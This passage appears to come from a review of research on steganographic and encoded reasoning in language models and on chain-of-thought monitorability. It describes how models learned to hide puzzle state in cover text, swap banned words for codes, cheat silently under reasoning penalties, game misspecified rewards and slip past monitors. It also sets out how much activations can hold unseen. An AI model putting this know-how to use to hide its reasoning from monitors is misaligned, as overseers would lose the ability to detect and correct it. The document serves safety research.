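| Model | Running total, messaging | Running total, steganographic reasoning | Shell game, messaging | Shell game, steganographic reasoning |
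|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 | 1,900 | not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 | not run | not run |

Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven combinations and took between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps as messaging. Two of the five failures, Inkling's and Qwen's on the shell game, are weak evidence because the team stopped those runs at twice the messaging budget, and some of the successes needed more than that.

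Qwen's success rate on the running total rose suddenly during training, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to see this ability coming. In tests over the first 4,300 steps, the model produced no fully correct sequences. The share of fully correct sequences stayed below 10% until about step 9,500, then passed 90% within roughly 900 more steps. Accuracy on individual values rose gradually in the meantime, so scoring each value separately would have given more warning than counting only fully correct sequences.

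### The packing task

Steganographic reasoning was much easier when the cover text was a solution to the knapsack problem. The task is to choose items with given weights and values so that their total value is as high as possible and their total weight stays under a limit. Schulz and colleagues asked for a crude solution, in which the model tries many random packings and reports the best one. Nobody expects a reason for any particular packing, so the model can use its choice of items to record the state of a puzzle.

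GPT-5.5 did this from a prompt alone. Over 24 steps of the lamp puzzle, its hidden record was correct at every position, and it got the final answer right 92% of the time. Without written working, it answered 45 of 50 ten-step puzzles correctly but only 46% of the 24-step ones, no better than chance, so it could not solve the longer puzzles in its activations alone, whether or not it used a shortcut. The other eight models in the test, including Claude Sonnet 5, lost track.

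Smaller models quickly reached the same point with training. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B got all nine values right within about twenty steps, whereas it got no more than two right in ordinary text.

In that run the model earned a reward for each correct hidden value, which ordinary training would never provide, so the team repeated it with a reward only for the final answer. Qwen3.6-35B learned nothing in 40 steps. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B reached 100% by step 30, and its hidden record became fully accurate over the same period. The record itself earned no reward, but keeping it helped the model get the answer.

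This is the most concerning result in the study, but the model didn't discover the whole behaviour by itself, because the prompt still described the scheme and asked for it. The text was also fairly conspicuous, with an average suspicion score of 5.2, compared with 1.2 at the end of the run that rewarded each value. The score was still falling when training stopped, so a longer run might have produced a better disguise.

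Users rarely ask chatbots for 24 random packings, but programming agents make many choices that hardly matter, such as variable names. Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors examine these choices especially closely.

### Changing one value to see what follows

Schulz and colleagues corrupted one value in the written record, a method called error injection, to check whether the successful models relied on what they had hidden.

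Suppose the inputs to the running total are 2, 1 and 1. The total resets to zero when it reaches 3, so the correct totals are 2, 0 and 1. The experimenter changes the second total in the model's record from 0 to 1. A model that relies on the record will add the last input to the false value and write 2, while a model that goes back to the inputs will write 1.

On the packing task, the two models trained with reinforcement learning carried the error forward in 84% and 71% of later values, so they were evidently using the text. After fine-tuning on the running total, Qwen3.6-35B followed an error in the first position only 2.5% of the time, one in the fourth position 45% of the time, and later ones 80% to 95% of the time.

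The obvious explanation is that the model can redo two or three additions in its activations but not seven. Schulz and colleagues estimate the limit at about three or four steps. The unsuccessful models also stopped getting values right at roughly this point, which supports the view that they had only been writing down what they could work out anyway.

Results for other models were less clear. Averaged over all positions, Nemotron-3-Super returned to the correct running total more often than it followed the error (43% against 28%), while Inkling-Small did the opposite after the same training. Many of the remaining values matched neither. A false value also creates a situation the model never saw in training. The test therefore shows which source of information the model follows when the two disagree, but the model may work differently when they agree. Schulz and colleagues call the evidence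 good but not conclusive.

The limit of three or four steps is specific to these models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a test in which the model follows a chain of lookups, each depending on the one before. GPT-6 Astra handled chains of up to ten lookups without error and without writing out any reasoning, while GPT-5.5 scored 63% on the test overall. A nine- or ten-step puzzle may therefore be too short to show whether a model like Astra needs its hidden text.

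### Why the combination might be so hard

Models learn to hide values and to reason in a code, but surprisingly, they struggle to do both together. Schulz and colleagues suggest that too much has to happen in a single forward pass, the run through the model's layers that produces a token.

In messaging, the model has to fit a given value into a sensible sentence. In encoded reasoning, it has to read the previous value, update it and write the new one, but its output doesn't have to make sense. In steganographic reasoning, it has to read and update the value, then fit the new one into a sensible sentence. Information can't move back down the layers within a forward pass, so the model has to complete these steps in order within the same stack of layers. It may not be able to do this until it has trained for a long time.

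This would explain the packing task. Where any choice of items is acceptable, the model doesn't need to think about the cover text at that point, so the task is almost the same as encoded reasoning. It would also explain why fine-tuning eventually works in some cases where prompting never does. But the experiments were not designed to test the idea, and Schulz and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis. One could test it by varying how demanding the cover text is while keeping the puzzle and the scheme the same.

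### How much the negative results can bear

These experiments made hiding easier than it would be in practice. The researchers told the models what to do and usually how to do it. The puzzles were also far simpler than anything a model would need to conceal to plan a serious attack. A model that fails under these conditions seems unlikely to pick up the same skill by accident.

Other features could make the results too reassuring. The researchers may have missed an easier scheme that works in any text. They consider this unlikely, because models that could design their own schemes didn't find one either. Karpov's test of hidden reasoning used only acrostics and no training.

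The larger gap is that nobody in these studies applied the strongest methods to the strongest models. Researchers only prompted the frontier models, and used reinforcement learning and fine-tuning mostly on small and medium-sized open models. On the packing task, only the more capable model succeeded, both with prompts and with a reward for the final answer alone. Schulz and colleagues could not afford larger runs and would like the safety teams at frontier companies to do them. Their results are good evidence about prompted frontier models and trained smaller ones, but a frontier model trained heavily with these methods could be quite different.

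An earlier Anthropic study, *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* (2025), is a partial exception. Karpov reports that in this study, prompting and fine-tuning against a monitor mainly led to misleading justifications rather than steganography.

To hide something in its chain of thought, a model must also be able to control what it writes there. These experiments deliberately left out that requirement by testing the answer instead. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little of this control. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor, is less likely to include incriminating information in it, and can sometimes get past the company's monitors when instructed to. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement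 learning and training on text from other models can both increase this control.

OpenAI's reassurance about Astra depends on the difference between leaving something out of written reasoning and disguising it there. The company has seen no steganographic reasoning, so it expects the risk of evasion to be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That inference is reasonable if the gap that Schulz and colleagues measured also exists in Astra, but models can now do much more without written reasoning. Their ability to leave things out is also limited, at least for now. When AISI told models to omit certain content from their reasoning, recent models did better than older ones but, according to 凤凰网, still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

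## When ordinary training pressure produces hidden or unreadable reasoning

In the experiments so far, researchers asked for hidden reasoning or deliberately rewarded it. No developer would do that in ordinary training, but one might well penalise a model for writing something undesirable in its chain of thought, or reward only its answers and ignore how its reasoning changes. Either can unintentionally make the reasoning less readable.

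### Why a penalty on the text favours a change of wording

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. Suppose that a model can pass the tests in a programming task by cheating. An attempt earns 1 point if the tests pass and loses half a point if the reasoning mentions cheating. Four attempts might score as follows:

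| Attempt | Score | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, fails the tests | 0 | −0.375 |
| Honest, fails the tests | 0 | −0.375 |
| Cheats after writing down a plan to cheat | 0.5 | +0.125 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | +0.625 |

Training at first makes both admitted and silent cheating more likely, but gives silent cheating five times the weight. Once the model cheats on nearly every attempt, the average score is above 0.5, and training starts to suppress admitted cheating. The model increasingly cheats silently and never returns to honesty, because honest attempts still score zero.

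The model can leave the plan out of its written reasoning if the cheat needs no planning. But when the model needs the plan as working memory, leaving it out lowers the score, and the highest-scoring attempts keep the plan in words the penalty doesn't cover.

### Banned words and their replacements

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied the effect of penalising a model for reasoning about reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. According to Skaf and colleagues, the incriminating reasoning disappeared but the hacking continued. This left open whether the model now did that reasoning in its activations or still wrote it in some other form.

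Skaf and colleagues therefore used tasks in which small models do much better with written working. The reward was

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - p_{\text{CoT}},$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ depends on the answer and $p_{\text{CoT}}$ is a penalty for banned strings in the reasoning. No prompt asked the model to hide anything.

In one task, a model with 3 billion parameters multiplied two numbers. When the researchers banned the asterisk, it wrote "times". When they banned the common words for multiplication, it used the code for a typeset multiplication dot. After they banned about 70 alternatives, it used a rare variant of the asterisk that wasn't on the list.

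In another task, the model tracked a coin through a series of flips, and the researchers banned the words "heads" and "tails". It learned to write "R" and "L" instead, and other pairs of letters in other runs. Unlike "times", these letters have no obvious connection to what they stand for. Only one of the three main runs arrived at such a code within six hours of training.

To check whether the model was using the letters, the researchers started its reasoning with a fixed letter for the first flip, which is wrong in about half of the puzzles. Accuracy fell from 98% to 56% with "R" and 55% with "L", but stayed at 98% when they supplied the same opening without a letter. The model was evidently using the letters as it had used the original words, so its method of solving the puzzle had not changed.

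The remaining task used stories about what various characters know and believe, and penalized the model for using certain characters' names. Accuracy dropped as the model used those names less, then recovered as it began to use nicknames and other stand-ins. It also replaced names that had never appeared in training, so it had learned to replace names in general, although its use of real names levelled off well above zero.

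In the multiplication and coin tasks, the researchers introduced the bans only after the model had learned the task. They also penalised very short responses so that the model couldn't get around the bans by writing nothing. We therefore can't tell from the results how often a model would choose a code if it could also write nothing.

### Relabelled, but not disguised

Schulz and colleagues rightly classify this as encoded reasoning. Someone who sees a column of "R" and "L" in the working for a coin puzzle will guess what the letters mean, and "times" is not a code. The only monitor was a program that searched for banned strings. Skaf and colleagues define hiding relative to a particular monitor, and they acknowledge that developers would probably use a much more sophisticated one.

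But a penalty was enough to make their models invent and use a code without any instructions, which the prompted models in other studies did not have to do. We don't yet know whether a better monitor would push a model from relabelling to disguise.

Guan, Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025. They trained a model the size of o4-mini on a broad range of tasks and rewarded it for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The model responded mostly by writing much shorter reasoning. The reasoning kept getting less informative after its length had stabilised, and some of it was single filler words such as "Weasel". Guan and colleagues think this is unlikely to be steganography but can't fully rule it out.

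In another run, they penalised any mention of three specific topics, including reward hacking. The penalty had a small effect in only one of their 13 evaluations, perhaps because the topics rarely came up in training. Neither run produced a convincing disguise, and Schulz and colleagues' reward for innocent-looking prose did not produce hidden reasoning either. Leaving content out seems to be a much easier response to a capable monitor than disguising it.

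### When developers grade the reasoning by mistake

OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the content of a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, but has sometimes done so by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a case in which the models that graded answers could also see the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of attempts in the relevant part of training. Anthropic made a similar mistake that exposed the reasoning of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of training episodes.

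OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the grades and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same score. Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is about rare content. If a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks it down only then, the penalty affects about 15 attempts in a million, too few to show up in average grades. Because the total amount of training is enormous, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the desire, and a general monitorability score would not change. Redwood put the chance that the accident had suppressed concerning statements of this kind at roughly 3%. It thought the accident was less likely to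 have made dangerous actions harder to detect, because a model that no longer mentions its goals may still write out the steps of a plan.

### Pressure on the answer can reach the reasoning

A developer can also affect the reasoning without grading it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a habit trained into one can spread to the other, an effect known as spillover. If a developer penalises answers that discuss a certain topic, the model may stop discussing it in its reasoning too. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes another route, in which a model may reach a high-scoring answer more easily by avoiding lines of reasoning that tend to lead to low-scoring answers. Redwood thinks it plausible that spillover does more damage than the small amount of accidental grading.

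Reasoning can also become uninformative because it never mentions what training rewards. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models with rewards that contradicted the task. For example, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded only answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit, while their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. Across three tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the answers that exploited the reward.

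This is an unfaithful explanation, not a code. The reward had changed how the model writes answers, and the model didn't need to work out a plan each time. Nobody had penalised honest reasoning, so never grading the chain of thought would not have prevented the problem.

Yan and Hewitt partly repaired it by having another model guess what the reward favoured and adding that guess to the training prompts. The reasoning began to mention the real goal, in phrases such as "We need to produce buggy solution", and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that additional training can also restore much of the monitorability that models lose under pressure from a monitor. Its method discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, and so from giving phrases new private meanings.

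### Drift when nothing rewards legibility

Even with no pressure towards concealment, reasoning can change because nothing keeps it readable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyse reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. They measure drift with relative entropy, the quantity that Cachin used for hidden messages:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[D\bigl(P_{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

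Here $x$ is a prompt, $P_{\mathrm{HL}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, and $\pi$ is the model's distribution.

The reward depends only on the probability of the correct answer $y$, which is a sum over every possible chain of thought $z$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\pi(z \mid x).$$

When training rewards only correct answers, a chain of thought in plain English and one in gibberish earn the same average reward if they lead to the right answer equally often. Sullivan and Koller prove that the chain of thought can therefore drift from plain English without limit while the reward never falls. Supervised fine-tuning limits this drift because it pulls the model towards a fixed set of examples.

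They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that better monitorability may have to come at the expense of performance. The theorem gives only weak support for this, because their measure counts any departure from human behaviour as drift, including an improvement. Suppose people make a slip in their reasoning 10% of the time, and a model writes the same plain English but slips only once in 1,000 attempts. Its drift is

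$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.999} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.001} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

With one slip in a million attempts, the drift is about 1.5 bits. It grows without limit as slips become rarer, even though every line is still readable.

There is some practical evidence for a trade-off between readable reasoning and accuracy. DeepSeek found that its R1-Zero model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that penalizing this made the text more readable but the model less accurate.

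Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on school mathematics, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. Other models read part of the reasoning, without the question, and predicted the trained model's answer. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from supervised fine-tuning, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, whereas the other two had to learn something new. This suggests that drift is a side effect of discovering new ways to solve problems.

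The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and after reinforcement learning Llama and Gemma still solved only 23% and 12% of the problems, so some of their reasoning may just have been muddled. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports a somewhat similar result for a small model, whose reasoning became much easier to monitor after training on easy or mixed problems than after training on hard ones.

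### Strange words in real models

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known model with an odd vocabulary in its reasoning. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has read an unusually large amount of such reasoning through Apollo's work with OpenAI. In an interview that 凤凰网 summarised in August 2026, Schoen said that words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade" became much more common as training went on. About a third of the time they meant roughly what they mean in English, but otherwise their meaning was too vague to determine.

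Some of these words seem to have taken on specific meanings. Schoen reads "craft" as the verb for turning private reasoning into a message for the user, as in "let's craft message to final". "Illusions" is harder to explain. It sometimes seems to refer to creating a false impression, but the phrase "disclaimer illusions" also appeared in the middle of work on a mathematics problem, which then continued as before.

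Later models have similar habits. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning that includes the line "Ear illusions." They also mention a tool that translates the milder jargon of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English, turning "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge".

### Code or residue

The strange words could be a code, or they could be a harmless by-product of training that persists because nothing removes it. In Schoen's explanation, which is closer to the second, the model develops shorthand, like a person's notes on their phone, because it has spare capacity and nothing requires it to reason in standard English.

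One way to test whether the strange text helps a model is to delete it. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, found illegible passages in otherwise sound reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller, removing them made the models considerably less accurate. This suggests that those passages, at least, are not pure residue. It is weaker evidence that they contain a code, because extra tokens can help a model even when they mean nothing. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does better with filler text. Replacing each passage with filler of the same length would better distinguish between the two explanations.

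Text can also be useful to the model without concealing anything. In a test based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to defect, or betray the other, Schoen saw a model call its running copy "Myself", with a capital M. The model wrote that Myself could defect because that copy would be gone after collecting the reward. The wording is strange, but an overseer can easily see what the model is considering, and a model that used odd language to hide its intentions would be unlikely to write this.

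In practice, an overseer cares more about whether the strange words cause a monitor to miss something. Guan and colleagues argue that their evaluations test this indirectly, because monitorability scores should fall if the words obscure information that a monitor needs.

### OpenAI's evaluation of large training runs

The suite has 13 evaluations, and in most of them the researchers can tell what the model did without reading its reasoning. In one, they give the model an impossible programming task, so if the tests pass, the model must have cheated. In another, they add a hint to a question and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. They also use math problems that can be solved only with certain theorems, and check whether the monitor can find one of those theorems in the reasoning.

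The score is the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

A monitor that flags cases by tossing a coin scores $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Guan and colleagues measured monitorability in successive versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max from two large reinforcement learning runs. Average monitorability rose at the start and then stayed mostly level, apart from a noticeable dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. It largely rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at this scale "does not materially degrade" monitorability, but cautioned that it had studied only two runs and that much larger ones might behave differently.

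This is some of the best evidence that o3's vocabulary is not a harmful code, since o3 was one of the two models. But the monitor was GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that shared quirks of language might have inflated the scores. The result therefore suggests that a related model can get what it needs from o3's reasoning, not that a person could. Sullivan and Koller's experiments suggest this difference may matter. After reinforcement learning, separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma were worse at following each other's reasoning than copies trained on fixed examples, even though they started from the same model and learned from the same problems.

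Averages can also hide changes in individual evaluations. During o3's training, monitorability fell in three of the simpler ones. In two, it probably fell because o3 wrote less. The third tested whether o3 would deliberately underperform, but o3 had almost stopped doing so, and the score became mostly noise. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's April 2026 release of part of the suite, which includes a correction for such noisy cases.

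### How well models control their own reasoning

Researchers measure how well a model can control its chain of thought by giving it a rule about how to reason, such as leaving out certain content, and checking how often it complies. A low score is only indirectly reassuring, because training could teach a model to conceal something even if it can't do so on request.

OpenAI's March 2026 study found that reinforcement learning reduced models' already limited control over their reasoning. By autumn, newer models had much more control. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes figures from OpenAI's system card for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the rule it was given for its reasoning in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The comparison arguably understates the change, because Astra can often solve the same problem with less text, and short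 reasoning is easier to control.

The cause is unclear. OpenAI attributes the loss of monitorability to greater capability and says it put no direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that capability probably doesn't explain all of it, because the change is larger than earlier trends would predict. It suggests that training data may now contain many examples of laboratories reading models' reasoning. It also notes that Claude models used to have much more control than OpenAI's, possibly because of Anthropic's accidental grading. Pachocki and colleagues now expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

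These tests measure what a model can do when told to. AISI's report on similar tests has no data on how often models leave content out in ordinary use, 凤凰网 notes.

### Disguised reasoning in deployed models

Deployed models have produced strange vocabulary, illegible passages and reasoning that leaves out important information. Nobody has publicly documented a deployed model hiding the reasoning it needs inside text about something else. Skaf and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mathew and colleagues in which pressure from the environment led models to develop hidden messages, but those models were in an experiment and were sending the messages to each other.

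OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could disguise its reasoning by asking it to solve mathematics problems alongside its main task without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning and actions. According to the system card, Astra could solve the problems, but the monitor detected the extra work every time. This result is part of why OpenAI believes Astra can't disguise its reasoning.

The monitor's task was easier than it would be in practice, because it was told to look for irrelevant mathematics. An overseer who doesn't know what a model might be hiding can't give such precise instructions. *Astra is hard to monitor* also points out that mathematics is unusually difficult to do without visible working, and speculates that a model like Astra could learn to disguise its reasoning if training rewarded it in small enough steps. Nobody has published a test of this on a model of Astra's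 ability. The official British assessment, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), is less specific, but reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

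## What activations can hold that the text does not show

A model that reasons entirely in its activations doesn't need to disguise its reasoning, because overseers can't yet read activations reliably. How much reasoning can go unnoticed depends on how much an activation can store and how much the model can compute before it has to write something down. The main limit is computation, since storage is hardly a limit, but recent models can compute far more without writing than earlier ones could.

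### Fitting a million features into 4,096 dimensions

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe an activation $h$ with $m$ entries as a sum of feature directions,

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $f_i$ is the feature's strength, which is zero if the feature is absent. Suppose every direction has length 1. If there are no more features than dimensions, the directions can all be perpendicular, and projecting $h$ onto $w_i$ gives exactly $f_i$. With more features than dimensions, some directions have to overlap, and the projection becomes

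$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle.$$

The second term is interference from the other features. The overlap $\langle w_i, w_j\rangle$ is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones.

In a space with many dimensions, almost all pairs of directions are close to perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, and the chance that they overlap by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. A set of $N$ directions has fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair goes over the limit is less than $N^2 e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. This is at most 1 as long as

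$$N \le e^{m\varepsilon^2/4},$$

so a set of that size with no overlap above $\varepsilon$ must exist.

For 4,096 dimensions and a limit of 0.1, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions. Doubling the number of dimensions squares that number, to about 784 million. Keeping 4,096 dimensions but relaxing the limit to 0.15 raises the guaranteed number to ten billion.

### Why the overlap does little harm

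Interference grows with the number of features that are active at once. Most concepts are irrelevant to most text, so a passage about tax law activates few of the features that a model uses for birds, chess or Portuguese grammar.

Suppose a model stores a million features in random directions, and 100 of them are active with strength 1. Each active feature adds interference of about 1/64 to the reading of any other feature. The signs are random, so the contributions partly cancel, and the total is typically $\sqrt{100}/64 \approx 0.16$. Active features then read as about 1 and inactive ones as about 0, each give or take 0.16. It is easy to tell whether a single feature is active, but with nearly a million inactive features, about 690 will read above 0.5 by chance. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves about one false alarm but misses about five of the 100 active features. With only ten active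 features there would be practically no errors, and with a thousand the readings would be nearly useless.

A better decoder can reduce these errors. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features that share a single dimension, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is either on or off, and is on with a small probability $p$. A decoder can read a positive number as "the first feature is on" and a negative number as "the second is on". It makes a mistake only when both are on and cancel out, so the share of each feature's variance that it recovers is

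$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 99% for $p = 0.01$. The best linear decoder, which can only multiply $h$ by a number and add a constant, recovers 50% no matter how rare the features are. An overseer who uses a simple linear probe and gets a poor score therefore can't conclude that the information is absent.

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, goes further. Its decoders look for the smallest set of features that would add up to the observed activation. For $k$ active features out of $d$, such a decoder can recover all of them exactly from a number of dimensions proportional to

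$$k \log(d/k).$$

For 100 features out of a million, $100 \ln(10{,}000) \approx 921$, so 4,096 dimensions would be enough even if the constant factor were as high as 4. The number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to $k$, while for a single linear map that has to work for every combination of $k$ features, it grows nearly in proportion to $k^2$.

These guarantees depend on how the directions are arranged. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A feature active on its own is easy to recover, but if all three are equally active, they add up to zero, which no decoder can distinguish from an activation in which none is active. Compressed sensing therefore requires every small group of directions to behave almost as if they were perpendicular. Random directions very probably meet this condition in a large enough space, but a trained model's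 directions aren't random, so researchers would have to test whether they meet it.

Decoding also requires knowing the directions. A model's later layers learned to use them during training, but an overseer has to estimate them from the activations, for example with an SAE.

### Why the ceiling is far above the usable capacity

A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most $\log_2 131{,}072 = 17$ bits. An activation with 4,096 entries, stored at 16 bits per number, has a ceiling of $4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ bits, as much as 3,855 tokens. The features in the example above need much less than this. Specifying which 100 features out of a million are active takes

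$$\log_2 \binom{1{,}000{,}000}{100} \approx 1{,}470 \text{ bits},$$

if every combination is equally likely. That is still the equivalent of about 86 tokens, in a single activation at a single position.

The ceiling counts every pattern of bits that memory could hold, but the model can only use differences that its later layers respond to. If those layers could distinguish only ten levels of each of the activation's 4,096 numbers, the ceiling would fall to $4{,}096 \times \log_2 10 \approx 13{,}600$ bits. Most patterns also never occur in a working model. The activation has to carry everything the model needs to write sensible text, which leaves less room for anything else.

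Computing with features is also much harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit for networks that calculate many yes-or-no features at once. A layer could store exponentially many such features, but under the assumptions of the proof, the number a network can compute grows no faster than about the square of its width. A hidden plan is only useful if the model can work it out and act on it, so the limit on computation is probably more relevant than the limit on storage.

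The usual meaning of "capacity", the number of bits a channel can carry, can also mislead here. The weights and the text so far completely determine a model's activations, apart from rounding errors. An overseer who has both can recompute every activation, so the activations add no bits of information. But they contain conclusions the model has drawn from the text, and a conclusion that takes up one bit, such as "this is a test", could matter a great deal.

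### Superposition without an overseer

This can happen even if a model has no reason to hide anything. A network with one dimension for two features, each independently on with probability $p$, could represent only the first. It would then make a mistake whenever the second was on, so the expected number of mistakes is $p$. If the features share the dimension, the network gets both wrong when both are on, so the expected number is $2p^2$. Sharing leads to fewer mistakes whenever $p$ is below one half, and reduces them by a factor of 50 when $p = 0.01$.

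Small networks learn such arrangements in training. As Shi and colleagues recount, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Depending on how rare and how important the features were, a network gave some of them a dimension each, packed others into shared dimensions and dropped the rest. The features that shared dimensions were often arranged in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. The networks were trained only to reconstruct the list accurately, and the experiment had no overseer to hide information from. Superposition in a language model is therefore not evidence of concealment, although it makes concealed content harder to find.

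### Neurons may be easier to read than expected

Each layer of a transformer also computes a longer intermediate list of numbers, called neurons. Researchers have long reported that many neurons respond to several unrelated things instead of standing for one concept, and superposition was the leading explanation.

Two studies suggest that this picture was too pessimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

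Both results are compatible with superposition. Counting the two signs separately allows a neuron to represent one concept when it is positive and another when it is negative, just as two features shared a single dimension in the earlier example. Features that rarely occur together can share space with little interference, so one would also expect a neuron to contribute only one concept at a time.

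A neuron that responds to several features is not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along perpendicular directions, rotating those directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features still don't overlap. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that random starting values can also cause neurons to respond to several features, even in networks with room for every feature.

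Readable neurons would be very useful to an overseer, who could interpret them without a learned dictionary. But a neuron with one main function may also have minor ones, and the remaining tenth is still many neurons in a large model. An overseer most needs to find rare content, and high average readability is weak evidence that rare content is readable. With only a list of readable neurons, an overseer would also not know what the model computes with them.

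### What a model can work out before it writes

How much a model can compute in its activations depends on its serial depth, the number of steps it can take one after another. An 80-layer model can run at most 80 layers in sequence to produce its first token, however long the prompt is. If it writes 100 tokens before answering, each token can carry a result back to the bottom layer, so the longest possible sequence grows to around 8,000 layers. This is why Korbak and colleagues argue that a model must write out some of its reasoning when a task is hard enough.

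The argument is about steps that depend on each other. A model with 80 layers can do a lot of work in parallel, and meaningless filler tokens give it room for more. But the filler is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it can't carry a result back to the bottom layer, and the model can't use it to run a longer chain of dependent steps.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that such tokens can be useful. They trained small transformers on problems such as whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, where a model can check many combinations at once. With a row of dots before the answer, the models solved problems they couldn't solve by answering immediately. However, the models learned to use the dots only from carefully chosen training examples, which suggested that ordinary models might not pick up the skill.

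GPT-6 Astra benefits from filler on some ordinary benchmarks. On competition mathematics, it gained 12 points with 500 filler tokens. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports gains of about 2 points with 10 tokens and 9.5 with 100, and no further improvement when the filler was increased from 500 to 1,000. The gain on graduate-level science questions was at most 4 points, and a short filler lowered Astra's score by 14 points on one test of strategic reasoning with numbers. Filler is therefore not a general substitute for written reasoning.

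### Measuring the limit in human time

Researchers express the limit as a time horizon. They record how long each task takes a person and how often a model solves it without written reasoning, then fit a curve to the results. After a correction for lucky guesses, the curve has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T)^a},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $P(t)$ is the model's success rate and $a$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon $T$ is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

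The Think Fast suite contains 37 public benchmarks, from arithmetic and chess puzzles to programming. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of 3 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, Think Fast forecasts that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

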